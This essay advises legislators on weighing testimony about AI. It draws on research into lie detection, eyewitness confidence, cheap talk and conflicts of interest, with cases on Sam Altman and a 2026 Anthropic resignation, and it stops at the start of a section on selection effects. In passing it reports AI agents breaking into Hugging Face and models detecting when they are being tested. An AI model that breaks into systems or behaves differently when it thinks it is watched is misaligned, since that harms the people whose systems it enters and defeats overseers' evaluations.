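Watching a witness adds little to reading the testimony. People who saw the speakers without hearing them judged honesty correctly 50.5% of the time, and people who only read transcripts did about as well as people who both saw and heard the speakers. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concludes that decades of research have not found a single reliable non-verbal sign of lying, although people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous (Levine, 2018). The 2020 paper also finds no scientific support for "micro-expressions", the fleeting facial movements that popular courses teach people to look for.

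Trusting demeanour can also do harm, because it favours some witnesses over others. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) found a strong correlation (0.59) between how incompetent people seem and how often others judge them to be lying. A vice president after a week of coaching will probably seem more competent than a junior engineer who loses her place in her notes, whichever of them is telling the truth.

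Bond and DePaulo found only mixed evidence that liars are easier to catch when they have more at stake, as someone lying to Congress does compared with someone telling a trivial lie in a laboratory. In experiments that varied how much speakers wanted to succeed, motivated liars were slightly easier to catch, but the difference disappeared when Bond and DePaulo compared motivated and unmotivated speakers across all the studies. Motivation had a clearer effect on how honest people looked. In silent video, observers judged 54% of unmotivated speakers truthful but only 47% of motivated ones, and Bond and DePaulo conclude that people who badly want to be believed look deceptive whether or not they are lying. A whistleblower who has given up her job to testify wants very much to be believed, so she may look deceptive while telling the truth.

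### Confidence and accuracy

Most mistaken witnesses aren't lying, and listeners often judge accuracy by how sure a witness sounds. Research on police line-ups provides a good deal of evidence about when this is sensible.

Jennifer Thompson, who had been raped, looked at police photographs for nearly five minutes before she chose Ronald Cotton and said, "I think this is the guy". The police told her she had done well, and by the trial in 1985 she was certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, Thompson wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she first picked him out. She was sincere throughout, including about how sure she had been.

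Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that the courts should have listened to her first answer. They think a witness's confidence is very informative under these conditions:

- The line-up contains only one suspect, who does not stand out.
- The person running it does not know which one he is.
- The witness knows that the culprit may not be there.
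- She says how sure she is immediately, the first time anyone tests her memory.

In one experiment that met these conditions, witnesses who were 0–20% confident in their choice were right 27% of the time, and those who were 90–100% confident were right 85%. Wixted and Wells also reanalysed three older experiments, counting only witnesses who picked the suspect, since the police already know that everyone else in the line-up is innocent. Among them, accuracy averaged 61% at the lowest level of confidence and 97% at the highest.

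BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* reports that Elizabeth Loftus, whose experiments founded much of this field, thinks Wixted overstates how accurate memory is. Wixted has since found 208 wrongful convictions with a record of the witness's first identification, and only 18 of those witnesses were confident at first. This is good evidence that doubt often disappears before the trial, but every case ended in a known mistake, so the sample can't show how often confident witnesses are right. In a recent survey, 90% of specialists accepted the narrower claim that confidence can be informative if the police follow best practice and record it at once. They also agreed that a confident identification in court is unreliable.

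A committee hearing is much more like a trial than an initial police line-up. By the time a former employee testifies, he has usually told his story to friends, lawyers and perhaps reporters, and some of them will have told him how important it is. Wixted and Wells describe experiments in which a single remark, such as "Good, you identified the suspect", raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation. It also made them remember having been surer when they made the identification. Witnesses who denied being influenced were affected as much as those who admitted it. Preparing for cross-examination raised confidence too, probably because rehearsal makes a memory more vivid.

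Public praise could make a whistleblower more certain without making her more accurate, and a practice session with lawyers could do the same to an executive. If an engineer wrote to a colleague on the day of a test that the result looked bad but might be a bug, that email is better evidence of how sure she had reason to be than anything she says two years later.

### How listeners reward confidence

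In one experiment in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues had people compare two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one unsure. At first, people found the confident witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, though the unsure witness had not claimed to be certain. After that, they found the unsure witness more credible.

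MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney think people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they learn something about a speaker's *calibration*, the match between how sure he sounds and how often he is right. This is a sensible habit, but members rarely discover an error while the witness is still in the room, so the confident witness keeps his advantage. Using calibration also takes concentration. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults, unlike children aged five and six, marked down badly calibrated speakers, but they made less use of calibration when they had a second task to do at the same time. Members who read their next question or answer messages during testimony are also doing a second task.

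Listeners can also overreact to an exposed error. If an executive gets the date of a product launch wrong, that is weak evidence about whether he is right about a safety test. A witness shows good calibration when the claims he is surer of turn out to be right more often, not when he attaches "may" or "could" to everything.

### What retelling did to John Dean's memory

Information people get after an event can change what they remember of it. In one experiment, Loftus showed volunteers slides of an accident in which a car stopped at a stop sign. Those who then heard an account that mentioned a yield sign instead were more likely to remember seeing one.

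The best-documented example from a legislature is John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer. In June 1973, he gave the Senate committee investigating the Watergate break-in a 245-page statement about dozens of meetings. He had used newspaper clippings to help him remember what he did on particular days. Some writers called him "the human tape recorder". It then emerged that Nixon had been secretly taping his own office, and the psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared Dean's testimony about two of the meetings with the transcripts in *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981).

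Dean testified that Nixon opened the first meeting, in September 1972, by praising Dean's handling of the case. Dean also said he had warned that the cover-up might unravel. Neisser found that hardly a word of this was true. Nixon did not open with that praise, and Dean had predicted that nothing would "come crashing down".

Dean was much more accurate about the first hour of the second meeting, in March 1973, when he had delivered a report he had rehearsed. But he barely mentioned the rest of the meeting. He also mistakenly placed Nixon's remarks about finding a million dollars in hush money at a meeting eight days earlier. He said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair to say the money was no problem.

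Still, Dean was right about what mattered most, that Nixon knew about the cover-up and was willing to pay for it. Neisser thinks Dean was trying to tell the truth, but had merged many similar conversations into a few vivid scenes and given himself a larger and wiser part in them.

Hard questioning did not reveal the errors. When Senator Howard Baker pressed Dean for Nixon's exact words, Dean hedged, then gave in and agreed that a compliment he had largely imagined was "close to the exact language". He also insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that is not in the transcript. Neisser suspects that the exchange made Dean more credible overall.

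This is only one case, and Neisser guesses that Dean's ambition made his distortions worse than most people's. But it suggests that a member should trust an insider more about what happened repeatedly at a company than about who said what at one meeting. She should be cautious even about the general picture, because the scenes Dean remembered fitted a theory that happened to be correct. A researcher who wrongly believes that his company is reckless could remember its meetings as more reckless than they were, and an executive could remember the same meetings as more careful.

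Press coverage is a particular problem for insiders who have left a well-known company. Some have read dozens of articles about events they lived through, and may honestly be unable to say which details they saw and which they read.

### Asking for details that someone can check

Dean's less dramatic remark that he had suspected Nixon of taping one of their conversations was more useful than all his quotations. Committee staff asked another White House aide, Alexander Butterfield, whether Dean could be right, and Butterfield told them about the recording system.

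The psychologists Galit Nahari and Aldert Vrij developed a way of detecting lies, the *verifiability approach*, based on whether the details in an account can be checked. Liars want to give plenty of detail because it sounds honest, but they worry that someone will check it. They therefore prefer details that nobody can check, such as what they were thinking, while truthful people are more likely to mention a named colleague, a phone call or a receipt.

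*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) combined 28 results and found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars. The average gap was 0.49 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.25 to 0.74. If the numbers of details follow a bell curve, sorting speakers by the best possible cut-off would be right about 60% of the time. This is better than 54%, but too weak to justify calling a witness a liar. A second meta-analysis, *The verifiability approach* (2021), covered 1,532 people and found a similar gap of 0.42.

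The early results were more impressive. When other researchers repeated one of the first experiments with 72 people, some of whom had stolen an exam, they found a gap of 0.49, compared with 1.14 in the original. Counting all the details, checkable or not, separated the two groups better (0.80). However, practitioners say they cannot count details during an interview, as Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*. The gap was also smaller when speakers had an incentive to seem credible, as every witness at a hearing does.

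Judging testimony by its checkable details may help with accounts of events, such as Alex Turner's account of sending 25 pages of proposals to Google DeepMind's chief, but it helps little with his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover. Even for events, a lack of detail can mislead, because a confidentiality agreement may keep a former employee from giving names. A company can also supply many checkable facts that are beside the point, such as how many people work on safety. It is better to ask for details about the disputed claim itself, and to tell the witness in the invitation that staff will check them, so that a truthful witness can bring what he needs.

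### Holding back evidence

Suppose a committee has obtained an internal memo showing that a model failed a safety test a week before its release. If a member starts by showing the witness the memo, he can fit his account to it. If she first asks whether any test before the release raised concerns, who saw the results and whether anyone wrote them down, he has to commit to an account before seeing the memo. An honest witness who remembers the memo will probably mention it, but a dishonest one who doesn't know she has it may deny that any such result existed.

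Psychologists call choosing when to reveal evidence to a suspect the *strategic use of evidence*. In a Swedish experiment that Maria Hartwig and her colleagues published in 2006, 82 police trainees each questioned a student who had or had not carried out a staged theft. All the trainees had the same evidence, but half had learned when to reveal it. The trained half judged 85% of their suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the untrained half.

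That is a much larger improvement than watching for signs of lying has ever produced, but the theft was simple and the evidence was reliable. The method works only if the witness doesn't know what evidence the committee has, and a company usually knows which documents it has handed over. If the memo came from a whistleblower, revealing it may expose her. A transcribed interview with a single questioner works better than five-minute rounds, in which one member can reveal the document while another is still leading up to it.

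A contradiction doesn't prove a lie, either. Dean's honest testimony contradicted the tapes repeatedly. A witness who gets the date or wording of a memo wrong has probably just forgotten. It is more suspicious if he denies that the test happened when the records show he spent a month arguing about it.

Other questioning techniques have done less well. Police interviewers sometimes ask people to tell their story backwards, on the theory that this is harder for liars. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* reports that the technique did not help observers tell true plans from false ones, and that in one experiment they did worse than chance. Legislators should therefore not expect it to reveal whether a company means to keep a promise about its next model. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, 22 interviewers conducted repeated interviews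 using questions designed to expose liars. The interviewers' own judgements were correct for 71% of the innocent suspects but only 40% of the guilty ones.

### How far the experiments apply to AI testimony

Most people in these experiments were students telling short lies about simple things. A company witness reads a technical statement that colleagues and lawyers helped write, so watching him is probably even less useful. In experiments that varied preparation time, Bond and DePaulo found that planned statements seemed slightly more honest than unplanned ones, and that people were slightly worse at telling which of the planned statements were lies. An answer to an unexpected question may therefore be a little more revealing than the opening statement.

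Experimenters also usually ask liars to say something false, so we can learn little from their studies about how to catch a witness who misleads with literally true answers. For example, he might say that the company ran hundreds of tests before release without mentioning the one that mattered. He may feel no guilt about this, and so show no sign of it.

Research on police line-ups doesn't apply directly to a chief executive who has only read a summary of a test, because he has no memory of the test itself. The engineer who ran the test, unlike a crime victim, can go back and check the log. Her confidence deserves much more weight if it comes from checking the log this morning than if it comes from remembering a meeting.

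Members have some advantages over the people in the experiments. They see many executives more than once, and Bond and DePaulo found that people who had already seen a speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. They also have more time. People who describe how they discovered a real lie rarely mention the liar's behaviour. They usually say it took days, weeks or months, and that they found out from physical evidence or from someone else.

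### Questions for any AI witness

A member with only five minutes could choose from these:

1. "Whom could my staff ask, or what could they look at, to confirm that?" Truthful people offer more checkable details on average, and the answer is useful even if this witness is an exception.
2. "Did you see that yourself, or did you hear or read about it later?" Loftus's volunteers remembered a road sign that they had only heard described.
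3. "What did you write about it at the time, and can we have a copy?" Encouragement makes people surer of a memory and also changes their memory of how sure they used to be.
4. "Which of the claims you have made today are you least sure of?" Listeners favour confident speakers until they learn how often that confidence is justified, and staff can compare the answer with what they find.
5. "Before the release, did anyone at the company raise this problem?" If the committee has a document that answers the question, the member should ask before showing it. The Swedish trainees who had learned to time their evidence were right about 85% of suspects.

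## What the witness stands to gain or lose

Even when legislators can't tell from a witness's manner whether he is honest, they can find out what he gains if they believe him. An executive whose shares would fall if Congress delayed a model has a reason to call the model safe whether or not it is. Economists have worked out how much such interests matter, at least in simple cases.

### Why words alone tell less as interests diverge

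*Cheap talk* means statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check, such as "safety is our highest priority". Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still carry information, but less of it the more the speaker's aims differ from the listener's.

Suppose the danger from a model could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only an executive knows the true figure. A legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the executive wants them 10 points looser. If the legislator believed whatever number he gave, he would understate the danger by 10. She would expect this and add 10 back, so he would understate it by 20, and so on, which means no exact figure from him can be credible.

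He can credibly give a vaguer answer by saying only whether the danger is below or above 70. She then sets the rules at the middle of the range he names, which is 35 for "below 70" and 85 for "above 70". When the danger is exactly 70, he wants rules at 60, which is 25 points from either outcome, so he has no preference between the two answers. When the danger is lower he prefers 35, and when it is higher he prefers 85, so he never gains by lying.

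With other gaps between their aims, the most informative conversation they can have looks like this:

| Gap between their aims | Answers he can credibly choose between | Her typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any number | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 |
| 10 | 2 | 18 |
| 25 or more | 1 | 29 |

Having only one credible answer means that she learns nothing, and her error is the same as if he had stayed at home.

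The executive tells her more when he admits to danger, because "above 70" narrows the danger to less than a third of the scale, while "below 70" covers most of it. For a campaigner who wants rules 10 points stricter than she does, the dividing line falls at 30, so his reassurance would tell her more than his warning.

In a real hearing, the member rarely knows how far a witness's aims are from hers, which makes his testimony less useful than in the model. But a witness who expects to testify again has some reason to protect his reputation, which the model doesn't include. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended the model to two experts. They found that a second expert helps if his bias is opposite to the first's, but that if both are biased in the same direction, the listener does no better than by hearing only the less biased one.

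### Why silence can give a company away

When a witness can hide a fact but cannot fake it, silence can reveal it. Suppose five companies have each tested a model, and a legislator knows that their danger ratings are 1 (the lowest), 2, 3, 4 and 5, but not which company got which. Outsiders can check any rating that a company publishes. If every company stayed silent, she would assume the average rating, 3, for each, so the companies rated 1 and 2 would do better to publish. She would then know that the silent companies average 4, so the company rated 3 would publish too. The last two average 4.5, so the company rated 4 would publish, and she could work out the last company's rating.

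Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument of this kind in 1981, and economists now call the process *unravelling*. It explains why a company with good results usually publishes them even when no law requires it.

But the argument assumes that the member knows each company has a result. Suppose we add five companies that never ran the test and whose models would also average 3. The companies rated 4 and 5 can now do better by hiding among them than by publishing, because the silent group averages about 3.4. The accountancy scholar Ronald Dye made this point in 1985. The argument also assumes that listeners are suspicious enough of silence, and often they aren't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports experiments in which people with bad results often kept quiet and listeners guessed too generously about what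 they were hiding.

A member can deal with the first problem by asking whether the company ran a specific test before she asks how it went. If the company ran the test and won't show the result even to cleared staff in private, she should assume the result is worse than average unless the company gives a convincing reason for withholding it.

### Statements that cost the speaker something

American courts trust some statements more because they go against the interests of the person who made them. Under Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court can hear such a statement second-hand if the person who made it is unavailable and a reasonable person would have made it "only if the person believed it to be true". Because this test concerns only belief, a mistaken statement can pass it. A man who admits that he owes money probably thinks he does, but he may have misread the contract.

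A *costly statement* is one that the speaker loses something by making, so it is less worth making if he does not believe it. The loss has to be one that an insincere speaker would refuse to accept. For example, giving up a month's salary is very weak evidence that a billionaire is sincere.

Suppose a legislator gives a 5% chance to some danger, and sincere researchers would warn of it 60% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. Insincere researchers would warn half the time whether or not it were real. If she thinks a researcher is as likely to be sincere as not, his warning should raise her estimate to 6.7%. If he then gives up so much in shares that she becomes certain he is sincere, her estimate should rise to 9.5%. Further sacrifice should not raise it any more, because giving up shares doesn't make anyone a better judge of danger.

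An executive who volunteers a minor flaw in his product may be trusted more when he then makes a large claim, so a legislator should compare how much the admission hurt his interests with what he wanted her to believe next.

### Which interests push which way

- **Executives** usually hold shares, so they benefit if investors think the product is powerful and if legislators think it is safe enough to leave alone. They also compete. When an Anthropic executive asks Congress for tighter limits on chip exports to China, he may be right about national security, but the limits would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Large companies can sometimes gain even from regulation of themselves, if smaller ones can't afford to comply.
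- **Current and former staff** have salaries, promotions and shares that they may lose by speaking. They also have friends at the company, and most want to think that they have spent their working lives on something worthwhile. Those who leave may keep shares, need a reference, or hold a grudge.
- **Critics and nonprofits** need donors, and a frightened donor may give more. A critic who has predicted disaster for ten years would find it embarrassing to announce that things look fine. Some also hold strong views about capitalism or technology that would survive almost any test result.

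A nonprofit's interests can conflict. Coefficient Giving, a large foundation, funds Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the foundation's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is therefore coming to depend on the valuations of the companies being examined.

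This would give evaluators a reason to go easy on the companies, while their need to seem necessary gives them a reason to find problems. Their bias is harder to correct for than an executive's because nobody has measured which incentive is stronger, so legislators don't know whether the testimony overstates or understates the problems.

### Sam Altman in 2023 and 2025

Altman seemed unusually free of financial interest when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, and Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI."

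Altman held no shares in OpenAI directly, but the company's website later said he had an indirect interest through a fund at the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had invested a small sum in OpenAI. In early 2024, Axios reported that he was also the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other AI companies. OpenAI said that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. He gave up control of it that spring. Helen Toner has said that he never told OpenAI's board he owned the fund.

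His other investments probably matter more. He was a large shareholder in Reddit, which agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with data, and in Helion, a fusion company that hopes to sell power to data centres. At his Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell praised Microsoft's contract with a fusion company in her state and wondered whether Altman would discuss it. In his opening remarks, he named Helion as a company he had worked on but did not mention his stake in it. He also said that the coming decade would be about "abundant intelligence and abundant energy", according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

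Altman's answer to Kennedy was true of his direct holdings, and his indirect stake was small, so none of this shows that he lied. But a senator who concluded that Altman had nothing to gain from OpenAI's growth would have been mistaken. A better question would have been, "What do you own, directly or through a fund, that would rise in value if OpenAI did well?"

His advice to the Senate also changed. In 2023 he proposed an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke safety standards. In 2025 he called requirements of this kind "disastrous", though summaries differ over what he was rejecting. Tech Policy Press describes it as a requirement that developers vet their own systems before release. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, describes it as government approval. The reversal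 would be clearer if Wildeford is right.

Altman explained his change of position by saying that he had learned more about how the world works and was "more afraid that it could go too far". Mowshowitz guesses that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood, which had changed with the administration. Both explanations could be true. Each position can also be read as serving OpenAI's interests. In 2023 the company led the field and a licensing requirement might have slowed its rivals, while in 2025 it had stronger competitors and wanted to build quickly.

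The 2023 proposal impressed people because it looked like a statement against interest. But Altman stood to lose nothing unless Congress acted on it, and Time magazine reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. A company's requests to legislators considering an actual bill are much better evidence of what it wants. And if a witness's advice changes with his audience, a member learns less about AI from each version. By September 2026 Altman sounded alarmed again.

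### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends.

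In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) summarises the researcher's argument that the companies' safety work is too weak for the pressure on it. He did not claim that the work was fake. He argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He also said he was leaving the industry.

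The next day he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had given up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months. Staff must stay six months before they own any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would have to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He added that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, and that colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive.

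In this interview, he volunteered that he had not seen Anthropic cut corners. That makes him more believable on some points, because someone who wanted to damage the company would be unlikely to say it. It also weakens his case on others, because his harshest judgement, that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, did not rest on an incident of that kind. A legislator who read only the posts might have assumed that it did.

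Forfeiting the shares is fairly good evidence that he meant what he said. Waiting two months would have been easy, and the company's records could confirm the dates. If a pause in AI development would reduce the value of his OpenAI shares, calling for caution also went against his remaining financial interest. But nobody has published what the forfeited shares were worth, and a person who disliked the job or wanted to be famous would have found them easier to give up. Other insiders, including Daniel Kokotajlo, have also given up money to speak.

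#### How his colleagues responded

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. VandeHei and Allen (2026) printed all three statements in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

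Hubinger's remark about the missing plan may be the most useful testimony in the episode. He is in charge of the work it describes, so he should know, and it is awkward for his employer, Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. A committee could also follow it up by asking Anthropic for whatever plan it does have. His 10% figure is also awkward for Anthropic, but his job doesn't put him in the same position to know it, and a committee has no similar way to follow it up.

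It was probably less risky for him than it would have been for an employee elsewhere, though. paddo, a software blogger, reports in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to keep building. Agreeing with a warning does not take much courage at a company whose chief executive talks like this. paddo concludes that Coxon and Amodei never disagreed about the facts. They do seem to have disagreed mainly about what to do, but agreement between two people from the same company does not prove that they are right about the facts.

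#### How Congress responded

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Solender reported that their proposals varied widely. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, a special session. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican who had introduced the kill switch bill with Lieu, said that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence.

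The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. But the House had four days left in session before the November elections, and its Republican leaders planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027.

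Members could have read nearly all of what was in the posts years earlier. The new facts were that a young man accepted a loss to repeat it and that his colleagues then agreed in public. Those facts are a sensible reason to think that people at the companies are sincerely afraid, but a much weaker reason to adopt any particular bill. Sanders's private briefing on 16 September seemed likely to offer at least some different evidence, because Stan lists Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, among the speakers.

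### Are extinction warnings advertising?

Within hours, critics were calling Coxon's posts publicity for the industry. The historian Lee Vinsel had coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that repeats a technology's inflated claims and so helps to sell it. He was mainly complaining about academics and journalists, but people now use the idea against the companies too. Set out in steps, the charge is:

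1. AI companies gain when people think their systems are immensely powerful, or when new rules keep out competitors.
2. Warnings of extinction help to bring these things about.
3. Insiders give the warnings because of those gains.
4. Legislators can therefore ignore the warnings.

Hardly anyone disputes that the companies would gain. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned.

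It is less clear whether frightening people produces the gain. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. But he has also studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes including efficiency and "entrepreneurial empowerment", so the companies seem to think that convenience sells better than fear when they pay for advertising.

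Warnings about AI may also put off investors. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that Hubinger's post might complicate Anthropic's share offering. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the offering was due to go ahead on 19 November, so the post had not stopped it, but that doesn't show whether the warnings raised or lowered the price. US securities law also restricts promotion before a share offering, so a planned publicity stunt would have been an odd risk to take.

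The part about regulation has a better basis, since Altman did propose licences when OpenAI led the field. The suspicion, as Ough (2026) explains in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, is that expensive rules would protect today's rich companies from new competitors. But the effect depends on the rule. Sanders responded to Coxon by proposing a ban on superintelligence, which would hurt the leading companies most.

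The dispute is mostly about motive. The researcher Parker Thayer found that people worried about AI had spread Coxon's posts in the first few minutes. He pointed out that these people share funders, two of whom, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are also investors in Anthropic. He found it suspicious that the posts appeared so soon before a radical AI bill. Elon Musk agreed and called it a "psy op". Musk owns a competing AI company, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, so his own interests and record do not all favor one side.

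Thayer's evidence fits a campaign, but it fits sincere concern among like-minded people nearly as well. People who have worried about AI for years follow each other online, so they would share a post like Coxon's at once, and they would take money from the few rich people who agree with them. To show that the insiders' warnings are empty, a critic needs evidence that they would have made those warnings even if they thought AI was harmless.

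There is a fair amount of evidence against the idea that AI companies use doom as a sales pitch. Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show the founders discussing the danger in private while they had no product to sell. Coxon says that executives tone down their fears in public, and VandeHei and Allen write that dozens of people inside the companies have sounded increasingly worried in conversations over several months. Gioino reports that when the New York City Council asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google how big the risk was, none of them could say, though a company using doom to sell its products would presumably have had an answer ready.

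Motives can still be mixed. An executive could sincerely fear AI and also know that saying so gets him invited to the White House. Serazio accepts this, writing that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". So a legislator should probably discount an executive's warning somewhat, especially just before a share sale, but discount a warning much less when it comes from a departing employee with no shares in the company.

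A warning given for profit can still be true. A fire alarm company gains from telling people that houses burn down, and it is right that they do. If the motive fully explains the warning, then the warning is no reason for the legislator to change her earlier estimate of the danger, which may not have been low.

Ball makes a subtler objection in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of very clever men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". The press then assumes that people who build a technology must know best where it will lead. Forgone equity doesn't answer this objection, because Ball doesn't doubt that the insiders are sincere. He is right that building a system gives someone only limited authority on its effects. But explaining how insiders came to believe in the danger doesn't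 show that they are wrong, and some of the relevant evidence, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer, doesn't depend on the myth.

### Experts who drift towards whoever hires them

An experiment on expert witnesses gives some support to Ball's suspicion that sincere people come to hold views that suit their industry. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and his colleagues describe paying 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. They falsely told some of the experts that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence.

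The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. On a checklist for psychopathy, which leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement, the gap reached about 0.85 standard deviations for some offenders. On a more mechanical scale, which mostly counts things like age and past convictions, it was at most about half that. Murrie had assigned the sides at random, so the difference could not be due to lawyers choosing friendly experts. The experts had met their supposed client only briefly, and nobody had asked them to skew their scores.

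An AI company's scientist may work for the same employer for years and own part of it, so she could easily feel a stronger pull toward its side than Murrie's experts did toward theirs, though nobody seems to have run an experiment to test this. The same goes for a researcher at a group that campaigns against AI. A legislator should expect more bias in an answer like "the model showed no worrying intent" than in "it completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks", and can ask what rule the scorer followed. Some of Murrie's experts showed no sign of bias, so a witness's employer is not enough reason to dismiss her testimony.

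Requiring witnesses to disclose their interests, the obvious remedy, can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers guess how much money was in jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, others if it was high.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than those who didn't know. Cain and his colleagues suggest that the advisers exaggerated more partly because they expected a discount and partly because they felt exaggeration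 was more acceptable once the listener had been warned.

Guessing the value of a jar is very different from judging testimony at a Senate hearing, where members have staff who can check a witness's claims. Disclosure can also work better when advisers are able to avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that people who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. An executive can't easily sell his shares before a hearing, but a think tank might be more careful about which donors it accepts. Members should not take the rest of a witness's testimony at face value just because he was candid about his interests.

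### What the House makes witnesses disclose

The US House of Representatives has a disclosure rule, known as "Truth in Testimony", for witnesses who do not represent a government. With their written statement, they must file:

- a curriculum vitae;
- any federal grants or contracts related to the hearing's subject that they or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months, and any such money from foreign governments;
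- whether they are a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary of an organisation with an interest in the subject.

The committee is supposed to publish this a day before the hearing if it can, and otherwise no later than a day after it.

The rule would reveal an AI company's Pentagon contract or a think tank's grant from a foreign ministry. The full curriculum vitae it requires would also have shown Toner's time on OpenAI's board when she testified in 2024. But she testified in the Senate, which has no equivalent rule covering all its committees. Altman gave both of his statements there too.

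The rule doesn't cover most of the interests that matter in AI testimony. It doesn't require witnesses to disclose shares, options or salary, so Coxon could have testified to a House committee without mentioning his OpenAI equity. It also doesn't cover a private foundation's grant to a nonprofit, even if the foundation's money comes from an AI investor. Agreements that stop former employees from criticising the company are not covered either, although they may affect what a witness says more than any grant.

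A committee can ask for all of this in its invitation without waiting for a rule change. The most useful question for each witness might be how the bills under discussion would affect his employer's income and the value of what he owns. If the answers arrive a week before the hearing, staff can use them to decide which of his claims to check first.

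## Who speaks, who stays silent and who is invited

A committee could hear only honest witnesses, know all their financial holdings, and still get the wrong idea of what people inside AI companies think, because the insiders who testify differ systematically from those who don't. Statisticians call this distortion a *selection effect*.

### Why a single warning says little

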